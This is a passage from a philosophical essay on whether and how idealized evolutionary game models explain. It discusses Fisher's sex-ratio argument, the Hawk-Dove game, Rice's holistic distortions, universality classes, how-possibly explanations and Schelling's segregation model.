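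Whether Fisher's model can explain a sex ratio also depends on the facts of the case. If 100 mothers lay their eggs in one place and their young mate there, Hamilton's formula gives 49.5% sons, and Fisher's assumption of random mating throughout the population is nearly true. With two mothers, the formula gives 25%. On Strevens's account, Fisher's model can explain the first ratio but not the second, although its assumptions are strictly false in both cases.

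The account is attractive mainly because it gives a reason for accepting some false models and rejecting others. But to apply the test, a biologist must know what a correct model would predict. A biologist who cannot correct an assumption may suspect that it is harmless but be unable to show it.

### Isolating the work of selection

Angela Potochnik applies the causal view to models that ignore genetics. She argues that such a model describes a "modular part of the causal process", namely how natural selection acted on a trait, and leaves out the rest. Orzack and Sober had called such models "censored" because selection is the only evolutionary force in them.

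Potochnik does not regard the omissions as a defect. According to Rice, she holds that the best explanation represents the causes that interest the people asking, applies to as many possible systems as it can, and is adequate. An explanation is adequate if the causes it cites make the outcome about as probable as all the causes together do, so adding any omitted cause should barely change the probability. Details of a species' genes would only hide what its behaviour shares with that of other species.

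The condition rules out the population in which only heterozygotes play Hawk. Given the payoffs alone, a large population should be very close to 60% Hawks, but the rule of inheritance makes that practically impossible, because Hawks cannot exceed 50%. The game therefore does not adequately explain the population's make-up until a mutation such as allele B lets Hawks exceed 50%. Potochnik relies on Eshel and Feldman's theorem to argue that game models will often be adequate for traits that have been under selection for a long time. Her argument therefore has the same limits as the theorem, and does not cover a sex ratio that depends on which chromosome carries the gene.

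Rice objects that leaving out causes does not necessarily make a model more general. For example, a Hawk-Dove game that includes the correlation coefficient ε represents an extra cause, yet it applies to more populations than the original game, which is the special case where ε is 0. Someone who values generality should therefore prefer the version with more causes. Potochnik can fairly reply that generality is only one of her conditions and that ε belongs in the model only if someone is interested in who meets whom. But this reply makes interest rather than generality the reason for preferring the simpler game.

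Rice also objects that a model can make an outcome probable without describing how it came about. Potochnik grants in a footnote that a model must represent the dynamics accurately to explain the outcome. This makes her account demanding, since biologists usually know much less about how a trait evolved than about its present frequency.

### When the path does not matter

In 1983 Sober used Fisher's sex-ratio argument to describe what he called equilibrium explanation, which explains an outcome without tracing how it came about. A population with 20 males and 80 females will move towards an even ratio, and so will one with 80 males and 20 females. Someone who understands why does not need to know which ratio the population they are studying started from. The explanation shows that the outcome would have occurred "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired".

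Strevens thinks this is still causal explanation. If a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a basin, we can explain its position without knowing where on the rim it started. But we have still said something about its history, because we have said that it started somewhere on the rim and rolled down one of a large class of paths. Rice accepts this but denies that the explanation gets its power from so little information. If it did, adding the ball's exact path should improve the explanation. Strevens does say that models give only limited understanding when they leave mechanisms in a black box, as many in ecology and economics do.

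Which of them is right seems to depend on what is being explained. The history of one population does not help explain why very different species have even sex ratios, because other species have different histories. But only that history can explain why the population took as long as it did to reach an even ratio, or why it has not yet reached one.

Equilibrium explanation also requires that different starting points lead to the same outcome. In divide-the-cake with random encounters, more than a third of starting populations end up in unfair mixtures, so the claim that fairness would have arisen anyway can't explain it in this model. That claim is much more plausible with a correlation of 0.2, when nearly every starting point leads to fair division. But the explanation then still depends on a fact about who meets whom, because the correlation makes the starting point unimportant. History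 matters even more between visible groups, where equal division is only one of several stable conventions.

### Relationships that are not causes

Rice goes further than Sober. In *Moving Beyond Causes*, Rice argues that many optimality and game models explain by showing how an outcome depends on constraints and tradeoffs, and that these dependencies are often not causal. Eric Charnov's generalization of Fisher's argument gives a simple example. If a son costs C₁ units of resources and a daughter costs C₂, the stable share of sons is

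r = C₂/(C₁ + C₂).

If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, the formula gives a share of one half for sons. If a son took one and a half times as much as a daughter, the share would be 40%. The formula can therefore be used to answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. For Woodward, a causal explanation must answer such questions about what would happen if someone intervened on one factor. He allows that an answer that can't be interpreted as the result of an intervention may be a non-causal explanation, and Rice builds on that concession.

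Rice argues that a causal description covers events in time, and Parker's model of dung flies contains no such events. It plots the eggs a male fertilizes against the time he spends, and the best copulation time is where the steepest line from the origin touches the curve. Rice also argues that a tradeoff is not a cause. Animals that eat more may run a greater risk from predators, but average food intake does not cause average risk in any obvious sense. No one can intervene on the central tradeoff in Parker's model either, because that would mean changing the fact that time spent on one task is not available for another.

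These arguments apply better to some models than to others. The replicator equation describes change over time, so the point about timeless graphs applies to a test for an ESS but not to this equation. People can also imagine intervening on many of the payoffs. If an experimenter blunted a species' weapons so that injuries reduced fitness less, the Hawk-Dove game predicts more Hawks. Feeding parents in a way that reduced the resources they needed to raise sons would likewise be an intervention on a quantity in Charnov's formula.

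Fisher's argument does contain one relationship that nobody could alter: all the males together have exactly as many offspring as all the females together. This is arithmetic, and it supports Rice's view better than the costs do. But the arithmetic holds just as well in a population whose sex ratio never changes. To explain why the ratio becomes even, we have to add that parents pass on their tendency to produce one sex and that parents with more grandchildren spread theirs more. Those are causes, so Fisher's explanation is partly causal and partly mathematical.

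Rice holds that an idealized model explains only if it represents the constraints and tradeoffs of its target well enough for the purpose, and only if selection tends to bring the target to the predicted state. Rice can therefore defend Parker's model as an explanation while denying, with Rohwer, that the basic Hawk-Dove game explains restraint. Parker measured how long the flies searched and how many eggs they fertilized, whereas V and C in the Hawk-Dove game are not measurements of any animal.

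### Can we separate the true parts from the false ones?

Strevens, Weisberg and Potochnik all need to separate what a model gets right from what it distorts. In the 2018 paper, Rice argues that this is impossible for many models. Optimality models usually assume perfect inheritance, constant selection, non-overlapping generations and an infinite population. Together, these assumptions distort the process of selection itself, which the model is supposed to get right. In real populations selection and chance act together, so a model that removes chance also misdescribes selection. Rice calls such models holistic distortions, meaning that the whole model is an idealization, with no accurate part that can be separated from the false assumptions.

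Rice adds that modellers often need these distortions for their mathematics. In physics, a sharp transition between liquid and gas appears in the equations only if the number of particles is infinite. Rice argues that biologists similarly assume infinite populations so that they can use the laws of large numbers, and that the explanation would be lost without this assumption.

The Hawk-Dove game gives this claim only limited support. A biologist can calculate the balance between Hawks and Doves in a population of 1,000 animals, and explain why both types persist for as long as anyone could watch, without assuming an infinite population. The biologist needs that assumption only to claim that the mixture lasts forever.

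Rice's main biological example also shows more separation than the argument allows. Eiders are sea ducks that winter among Arctic ice and dive for mussels. Diving is most productive in the middle of a foraging period, when the current is slack, yet the ducks often dive most at the beginning and end. In 2010 Joel Heath and colleagues modelled a whole tidal cycle of 372 minutes. In each minute a duck could dive, rest on the water or climb onto the ice, and the model tracked its stomach contents and energy reserves. The best plan was to dive heavily at both ends of the period, because a full duck has to stop and digest.

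Heath's team found that this model, which combined profitability, digestion and the tide, fitted the ducks' behaviour better than a model that considered only the time available and one that considered only how profitable each dive was. If all three shared the usual assumptions about inheritance and population size, those assumptions cannot explain the difference in fit. The comparison is therefore evidence that digestion mattered, even though every model in it was false as a description of how the ducks evolved. We may still be able to identify what one part of a model contributes, even though Rice is right that a modeller cannot always correct one assumption without changing others.

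Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that scientists can check and justify an idealization without removing every falsehood from the model. They identify at least three kinds of procedure for doing so. In their view, philosophers have themselves idealized de-idealization, the replacement of false assumptions with more realistic ones, by treating it as a full reversal. Their examples come from physics, but the idea fits evolutionary game theory well. Adding ε to the Hawk-Dove game shows that the prediction of 60% is sensitive to who meets whom, even though the population is still infinite and asexual and the formula for ε is itself a simplification.

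Work in political philosophy also challenges the distinction between truth and distortion. Charles Mills objected to theories of a perfectly just society because they contain idealizations rather than just abstractions. Leif Hancox-Li replied in *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice* (2017) that formal models of injustice do not support this distinction. Hancox-Li argued that either the distinction exists only relative to a modeller's purposes, or every model in political theory contains idealizations.

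O'Connor's model of bargaining between two visible groups has no information about wealth, but whether it omits wealth or misrepresents it depends on the question. It only omits wealth if the question is whether visible membership alone can lead to unequal division. If the question is why two actual groups divide things as they do, the model falsely treats rich and poor people as equally able to walk away from a bad offer. Hancox-Li still thinks political theories should pay more attention to oppression by race, class and gender, but for reasons that do not depend on the distinction between omitting and misrepresenting.

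The causal view can survive this argument, because which causes make a difference also depends on the question. But this dependence means that we need to know what the modeller is trying to explain, as well as the equations, before we can tell which parts of a model are accurate and which are idealized.

### Universality

If a model is distorted throughout, its success needs some other explanation, and Rice thinks physics provides one. When systems with very different parts show the same large-scale behaviour, physicists call this universality and say the systems belong to the same universality class.

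The bell curve is a familiar case. If we score a coin toss as +1 or −1, add two scores and divide by √2, the result is 0 half the time and about +1.41 or −1.41 a quarter of the time each. We then add two independent results of this kind, divide by √2 again, and keep repeating the procedure. The distribution of scores approaches a bell curve, which mathematicians call a fixed point because the procedure leaves it unchanged. A die leads to the same curve if we first rescale its scores to have the same average and spread as the coin's. Coins and dice are therefore in the same universality class, and the procedure shows that the number of sides is irrelevant to the final shape. It also shows that finite spread is relevant, since scores with an infinite spread do not lead to this curve.

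A universality class is like a basin of attraction, except that it contains whole systems and models, while a basin contains possible starting populations of a single model.

Robert Batterman and Rice applied this idea to explanation in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). A minimal model is a caricature that keeps only what a pattern of behaviour requires. Their example from physics represents a fluid as particles that jump in one of six directions between points on a hexagonal grid. Real fluids don't move this way, but averages over many particles reproduce features of real flow, such as its speed profile across a pipe. Physicists can explain the match by repeatedly replacing groups of neighbouring points with their average. This removes the details that distinguish the fluids and leaves a few shared features, such as the conservation of momentum. Batterman and Rice hold that the grid model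 explains because of this demonstration, not because it resembles a fluid.

Their biological example is Fisher's argument. Species with even sex ratios live in very different ways, but in all of them a parent who has one fewer son can have a fixed number of additional daughters. This linear tradeoff puts them in the same class as Fisher's imaginary population. If sons and daughters require equal resources, the stable ratio is one to one throughout the class, however the animals feed, court or raise their young.

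The comparison with physics is loose because biologists have no general procedure, like averaging over neighbouring points, for removing the irrelevant details of a species. They found the limits of Fisher's class by changing assumptions one at a time. A population falls outside the class if a gene on the Y chromosome controls the sex ratio, or if the offspring of a few mothers mate with each other. Biologists discovered both exceptions by asking what difference a particular cause would make, which is the method Strevens would use.

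Rice also allows a universality class to be as small as one real system and one model. Shared behaviour in such a class amounts to little more than a correct prediction, and Rice had argued in 2012 that correct predictions are not enough for an explanation. The explanation then depends entirely on showing that the differences between the system and the model do not matter.

### Lange's objections

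In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), Marc Lange raises three objections to Batterman and Rice. First, if a model explains a real system because both are in the same class, the real system should explain the model equally well, but scientists never explain a simple model by citing a messy real system. Second, membership in the class is itself a common feature of the model and the system, so Batterman and Rice's account seems to be one of the common-features accounts they set out to replace. Third, they fault those accounts for not explaining why the common features are so widespread. Lange replies that an explanation of a fluid's behaviour by some symmetry is not incomplete merely because it doesn't explain where the symmetry came from.

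Travis McKenna defended Batterman and Rice in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2021). McKenna argues that Lange mistakes what they want to explain. They want to explain a pattern that many different systems share, and they do so by showing that the differences between the systems are irrelevant. On this reading, the model does not explain any particular system, so the question of why the system does not also explain the model does not arise. McKenna also holds that the questions about the common features must be answered, because otherwise the match between a caricature and a real system could be a coincidence.

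This deals with the asymmetry. But if Fisher's model does not itself explain why a given population of ducks has an even sex ratio, a biologist must show that the ducks belong to the class, which means finding out how much parents invest in each son and daughter, how widely the ducks mate and which parent's genes control the ratio. On the causal view, the biologist would have had to check largely the same facts.

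On the charge of collapse, Batterman and Rice never denied that members of a class have features in common. They hold that sharing features is not enough to explain, and that the explanation comes from showing that those features are necessary and the rest irrelevant. Lange's objection still has force in the case of Fisher's argument, because a defender of common features can accept this demonstration as evidence that the model includes the right features. The remaining disagreement is about whether the demonstration is part of the explanation or a reason for believing it. It seems to be a reason for belief when the question is why one population has an even sex ratio, but part of the answer when the question is why so many unlike species have one.

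### Toxic bacteria and shares of the harvest

The strains of *Escherichia coli* that compete in a rock-paper-scissors cycle are a good test of these accounts, because experimenters can change the conditions and observe the outcome. The causal view fits this case well, because the model represents the cycle of advantage and the local interaction that preserves it. When experimenters removed the local interaction by mixing the culture, one strain took over. Potochnik's version also fits. Bacteria normally pass on their toxin genes by copying themselves, so the model omits nothing by ignoring sexual inheritance.

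Sober's equilibrium explanation fits the bacteria less well because the strains survive by displacing one another, without settling at a fixed mixture. A modeller could still show that they persist from many starting arrangements. The bacteria pose more of a problem for Rice's claim that nobody could alter one tradeoff and leave the others alone. As Rice would expect, changing the nutrients alters several things at once, including growth rates and toxin release. But researchers have also engineered strains whose toxins differ in strength, which comes close to changing one payoff at a time. Universality is useful mainly for broader questions, such as why lizards and bacteria both have cycles of advantage. The answer there seems to be that their games share a structure.

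It is harder to tell whether Young and Burke's model explains the harvest contracts in Illinois. On the causal view, it does so only if landowners and tenants actually responded to both income and local custom, and the contracts alone cannot establish that. It is also unclear whether the model meets Potochnik's condition, since nobody knows whether adding another influence, such as the example of respected farmers, would change the model's predictions.

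In an explanation by universality, a model with the wrong learning rule could still help to explain why neighbours share a custom and distant regions differ, if modellers could show that a wide range of rules produce this pattern. The choice of rule would then be irrelevant to the pattern.

But the tenants' share also tends to be larger where the soil is poorer. People who only followed the majority would preserve whatever share their district started with, so conformity alone would not make shares vary with the soil unless the first contracts already did. To explain this part of the pattern, a model has to be right that income affected what farmers agreed to at some point. The same model may explain why neighbouring farms have the same contract even if it is inaccurate about how farmers learn, but it may have to be accurate about this to explain why contracts differ between north and south.

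## Showing that something is possible

A model too inaccurate to explain how something came about may still show how it could have. Philosophers call the first kind of account a how-actually explanation and the second a how-possibly explanation. Maynard Smith and Price were looking for a how-possibly explanation in 1973, when they asked whether selection between individuals could produce restraint in fighting "even in theory".

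Restrained fighting could evolve because Retaliators injure Hawks and because an animal that retreats unhurt may get another chance to mate. In the simulation, an animal lost no points by retreating but lost 100 if it was seriously injured. Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that if retreating also took away 100 points, Hawk would be the best strategy. This would be the case in a species whose members' reproductive success depends entirely on a single fight.

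Even the original payoffs allow an outcome other than restraint. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) reported that Gale and Eaves had found a second stable state in the same simulation, a mix of Hawks and Bullies. Bullies attack but back down if the opponent fights back. With the payoffs published in 1973, the population balances at about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, and both strategies average 20.4 points. A Mouse in this population would earn 19.5, and the two retaliating strategies less than 14, so none of them can invade. A third of contests are between two Hawks and end in serious injury.

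The same assumptions therefore allow both restraint and frequent violence. Maynard Smith and Parker wrote that the outcome in a given species would depend on how its ancestors behaved. The simulation shows only that individual selection can produce restraint.

### Explanatory without being an explanation

Rohwer and Rice argue that Weisberg's three kinds of idealization do not cover the purpose of models like the Hawk-Dove game, so they add a fourth, hypothetical pattern idealization. The modeller invents a situation that could produce a widespread pattern, without trying to describe how any real population came to show it. For example, snakes, deer and antelopes all hold back in fights, but they have different weapons and fight over different things. By assuming that the prize translates directly into offspring, a modeller can use one game for contests over mates, food or territory. Replacing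 this assumption with facts about deer would make the game less relevant to snakes. Rohwer and Rice therefore think modellers should keep such assumptions even when they have the computing power to remove them.

They also distinguish between being an explanation and being explanatory. An explanation must accurately represent what produced the outcome. To be explanatory, a model only has to be able to justify true beliefs about the phenomenon and help someone see how those beliefs bear on why it occurs. Every explanation is therefore explanatory, but a model can be explanatory without being an explanation. The Hawk-Dove game justifies the belief that restraint is compatible with individual selection in many kinds of population. That belief is relevant to why animals hold back, even if something else causes the restraint in a particular species.

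Rohwer and Rice add that making the game more realistic would not help it serve this purpose. This is true only if the claim under test is very general. One consistent counterexample refutes the claim that individual selection can never produce restraint. But if a critic says that it cannot do so in animals that reproduce sexually, a model of asexual animals does not answer the objection. That requires a more realistic version of the game, such as one in which a gene with two alleles determines how the animals fight. Hawks and Doves still persist together in this version, even if only heterozygotes are Hawks. More realistic versions like this one give biologists a reason to think that restraint is possible in real animals too.

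### Credible worlds

The economist Robert Sugden thinks the best models offer more than counterexamples. His favourite case in *Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, which he considers one of the earliest evolutionary game models with local interaction. Schelling asked readers to scatter dimes and pennies over a board of 64 squares, leaving some empty. A coin stays where it is if, for example, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own type. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition.

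A penny surrounded by three pennies and five dimes stays where it is. But if one of those three pennies leaves, only two of the first penny's seven remaining neighbours are pennies, so it moves too, which may cause other coins to move. The board usually ends up sharply divided, even though no coin needs to be in a local majority to stay put. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

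Schelling's model shows that segregation can arise without deliberate policy or a strong wish to live among one's own group. Sugden argues that Schelling wanted to do more than show this, because he also described how black and white baseball players choose tables in a cafeteria. Those observations would be irrelevant if he only wanted to show that such segregation is possible.

Sugden instead regards the model as an imaginary city that could have existed. If we know that housing is segregated in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit, we may infer that it is also segregated in Cleveland, because similar forces probably operate there. Sugden thinks we can reason in the same way from an imaginary city to a real one, with more confidence the more credible the imaginary city is. He compares this credibility to that of a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but behave as people might. The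 assumptions of a credible model fit together and agree with what we know about causes in the real world. If people in a model calculate perfectly in one situation and follow crude habits in another for no apparent reason, readers may suspect that the modeller chose the assumptions to get the result.

The Hawk-Dove game is a harder case. In a 2009 passage that Rohwer and Rice quote, Sugden observes that the game uses accepted principles of biology in an imaginary world. Some features of that world, such as asexual reproduction and behaviour that depends entirely on genes, seemed to him "modeling conventions rather than accepted principles", so he found it hard to see the game as isolating a tendency in real animals. Sugden also came to regret calling Schelling's approach clearly realist. He accepted that many modellers see themselves as exploring concepts, but still thought the idea of credible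 worlds described a significant part of what they do.

An inference from a credible world can easily go wrong, because different causes can produce the same effect. Schelling's model city and Chicago are both segregated, but *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann 2016) points out that the model treats income and education as irrelevant. The model also starts with people scattered at random, and Chicago's inhabitants never were. A credible model gives us a reason to investigate whether mild preferences contributed to segregation in Chicago, but we can't use it to determine how much they contributed.

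### The charge of irrelevance

Alexander's more basic objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, amounts to a dilemma. Someone who uses divide-the-cake to explain why people share windfalls equally may mean that the custom actually arose as it does in the model. But the custom's origin was a unique historical event, and only evidence from fields such as archaeology and anthropology can establish what happened. A modeller can get almost any result by adjusting the starting population and the learning rule, so they would have to check both against the evidence. It is then unclear what the model would add.

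Or they may mean only that the custom could have arisen this way. But people do share windfalls equally, so we already knew this was possible. We also don't usually need a model to learn that a custom lasts, since we can observe that directly. Alexander concludes that evolutionary game explanations of social phenomena are incomplete even at their best.

The second half of the dilemma confuses knowing that something happens with knowing that a particular process could produce it. In 1973 biologists knew that animals limited their fighting, but many doubted that this could evolve unless selection favoured whole groups. Schelling's readers knew that cities were segregated, but not that mild preferences would be enough to segregate them.

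A model can also show that a supposed cause is unnecessary. Maynard Smith and Parker studied contests between an owner and an intruder who are equally strong and have the same amount to gain. They gave no real example, because they thought that any actual difference between two animals would probably affect their strength or the value of winning. They argued that such effects "need not exist" for ownership to settle a contest. After that, no one could object that an owner's advantages are too small to explain why intruders leave.

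The same analysis suggested that biologists might find owners giving up territories to intruders who value them less. Suppose a territory is worth 6 to its owner and 4 to an intruder, and an injury costs 10. If intruders always attack, an owner who fights back earns (6 − 10)/2, or −2, on average, so owners do better to leave. Maynard Smith and Parker called such arrangements paradoxical and thought they would seldom evolve. In a related game, they showed that a population that ignored the difference in value would evolve towards the common-sense convention instead. By 1982, as Sugden notes, Maynard Smith knew of a few apparent cases in nature, and he took their rarity as evidence that paradoxical conventions are possible but unlikely.

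These replies are most convincing when people had doubted that the process could produce the outcome. They help Skyrms less than Maynard Smith and Price, because it is not very surprising that people who learn from success could come to share equally, though his model does show that they need no prior concept of fairness. A possibility has to be demonstrated only once, so later models with the same result must be useful in some other way, such as by showing which assumptions matter.

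Working out what follows from known conditions is harder than the first half of the dilemma implies. Suppose historians established that early farmers copied successful neighbours. They would still need a calculation to find out whether equal division would spread. In the lattice models, it was much more likely to spread when players kept the same neighbours. Intuition is also unreliable here, as biologists discovered when models showed that signallers with identical interests can fail to communicate. Alexander suggests that a model supported by historical evidence would simply be part of sociology or anthropology. That may be so, but the model would still be relevant because it would be a necessary step in the sociological explanation.

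### Which possibilities are worth having?

Alexander's remark that modellers can get almost any result raises a problem for how-possibly explanations in general, because if they are too easy to produce, having one is no great achievement. Çevik (2025) reports that philosophers who think economic models explain mostly regard them as explanations of this kind. In *How-Possibly Explanations in Economics: Anything Goes?*, Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien (2020) say that how to assess the value of such explanations is an open question.

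Part of the difficulty is that "possible" can mean either that a process is capable of producing an outcome, or that it may have done so in a particular case, given everything else we know. The stag-hunt story about big-game hunting describes a process capable of producing cooperation, but the evidence about gathering makes it an unlikely account of how our ancestors came to cooperate. Conversely, before 1973, biologists had no evidence that ruled out individual selection as the cause of restraint, but they lacked a convincing demonstration that it could produce restraint.

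To show that a process can produce an outcome, a modeller must derive the outcome correctly from assumptions that could all be true at once. How much this tells us about real cases depends on how special the assumptions are. Maynard Smith and Price reported that moderate changes to their numbers would not affect the advantage of restraint, though very large changes would. Birth-death updating can favour cooperation even when the benefit of cooperating barely exceeds the cost, but only if some neighbours have vastly more contact than others. Both results show that something is possible, but the conditions for restraint are much easier to imagine in nature.

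Robustness depends on which assumptions a modeller holds fixed. Schelling's result survives many changes to the shape of the board and the size of the neighbourhood. But the philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that if people always want more integration, the pattern of segregation depends on the layout of the space. Sugden replied that this replaces the preference Schelling was investigating with a completely different one. He is right that the objection leaves Schelling's claim intact, but anyone who applies the model to a real city still needs to find out which of these preferences its residents have.

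A plausible possibility also has to fit the known facts. The replicator model of divide-the-cake meets a weak version of this standard, since people sometimes learn from success. It would meet a stronger version if observers had seen people revise their demands this way when dividing things in daily life.

### What toy models help us understand

Reutlinger and his co-authors use the term "toy model", without meaning to belittle, for a model that is extremely simple and highly idealized. Experts can grasp such a model easily, whereas a complex climate model can be solved only by computer simulation. Whether a toy model helps us understand what actually happens depends partly on whether it is based on a well-confirmed theory.

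Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model embedded if it belongs to a well-confirmed theory. For example, astronomers can calculate the Earth's orbit from a model that contains only the Sun and the Earth. The model ignores the other planets, but astronomers can use Newton's theory to work out how much difference they make. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that embedded toy models can, under certain conditions, help us understand how something actually happens. Autonomous toy models belong to no well-confirmed theory, and some of them are best interpreted as showing only how something could happen. Schelling's checkerboard is their main example.

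Another example is a model of the economy developed by physicists in 2000. The people in it have no characteristics except how much money they have, and they exchange money much as colliding gas molecules exchange energy. The model reproduces the main features of the distribution of incomes in many real economies. This suggests that such a distribution can arise without preferences or plans. Real people have both, so even a close match with the data does not show that the model describes how they get their incomes.

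Evolutionary game models fall on both sides of this distinction. Reutlinger and colleagues think Fisher's sex-ratio model is embedded in Darwinian theory. When the model fails for fig wasps, biologists can use the same theory to work out why, as Hamilton did. Divide-the-cake is closer to Schelling's checkerboard if players learn their demands, since theories of learning are less settled. The Hawk-Dove game is somewhere in between. Natural selection is well established, but no theory supplies the values of V and C for a given species, so biologists have to measure them.

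### From possible to actual

In *Who Is Afraid of Model Pluralism?*, Veit describes three steps that could turn evolutionary game models into genuine explanations. Researchers first use several models to explore different ways a phenomenon could have arisen. They then use evidence from fields such as genomics, ecology and animal behaviour to rule out candidates. The models' assumptions about payoffs and strategies specify what to measure in this second step. Finally, researchers infer the best remaining explanation by judging how closely each model resembles the real system.

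Restraint in a species of snake might be explained by, for example, retaliation, selection between groups, or selection against injuring relatives. If retaliation is responsible, snakes should bite back when an opponent bites, and an injury should reduce a snake's later reproduction more than losing one contest does. If kinship is responsible, opponents should often be closely related, which genetic tests can check. Biologists could also compare species. On Maynard Smith and Price's account, restraint should be weaker in species where a male's whole reproductive success depends on one fight.

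Experiments can show which features animals respond to. By gluing a small lead weight to the back of a funnel-web spider that would probably have lost a contest, researchers have made it win. The spiders evidently respond to their opponent's weight, as they must in a model where the lighter spider withdraws. The experiment does not show how this response evolved. Since the 1973 payoffs are compatible with both restrained Retaliators and a mixture of Hawks and Bullies, a full explanation of restraint would also need evidence about the ancestors' behaviour, perhaps from related species.

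Choosing an explanation by eliminating its rivals can also go wrong. Retaliation and kinship may both have contributed to restraint, so evidence for one is no reason to reject the other. The correct explanation may also be missing from the list, in which case the best remaining candidate would be wrong. Judging a model by its resemblance to real animals is unreliable unless researchers know which similarities matter. A model that depicts snakes realistically but gets the payoffs wrong could be less informative than a crude model with accurate payoffs.

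Veit's procedure reflects a broader view he calls model pluralism. In *Model Pluralism*, Veit (2020) argues that philosophers have drawn overly modest conclusions from the diversity of models, and criticizes the habit of generalizing from single models. On this view, the Hawk-Dove game need not explain restraint by itself, because biologists can use it alongside models of kinship, ownership and assessment, each of which may answer a different question.

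This is a sensible way to use simple models, but adding models does not add support for an assumption they all share. Having many models can also make it harder to choose among them, because several may fit the same facts. Additional models are most useful when they make different predictions about something researchers can observe.

Models of fair division make different predictions depending on how people choose whom to imitate. Equal division should spread into a district where everyone demands too little if people copy successful neighbours, but not if they follow the majority. Records of how the boundaries between such customs moved over several generations would help to show which they did, provided that migration or a change in the law had not moved the boundaries.
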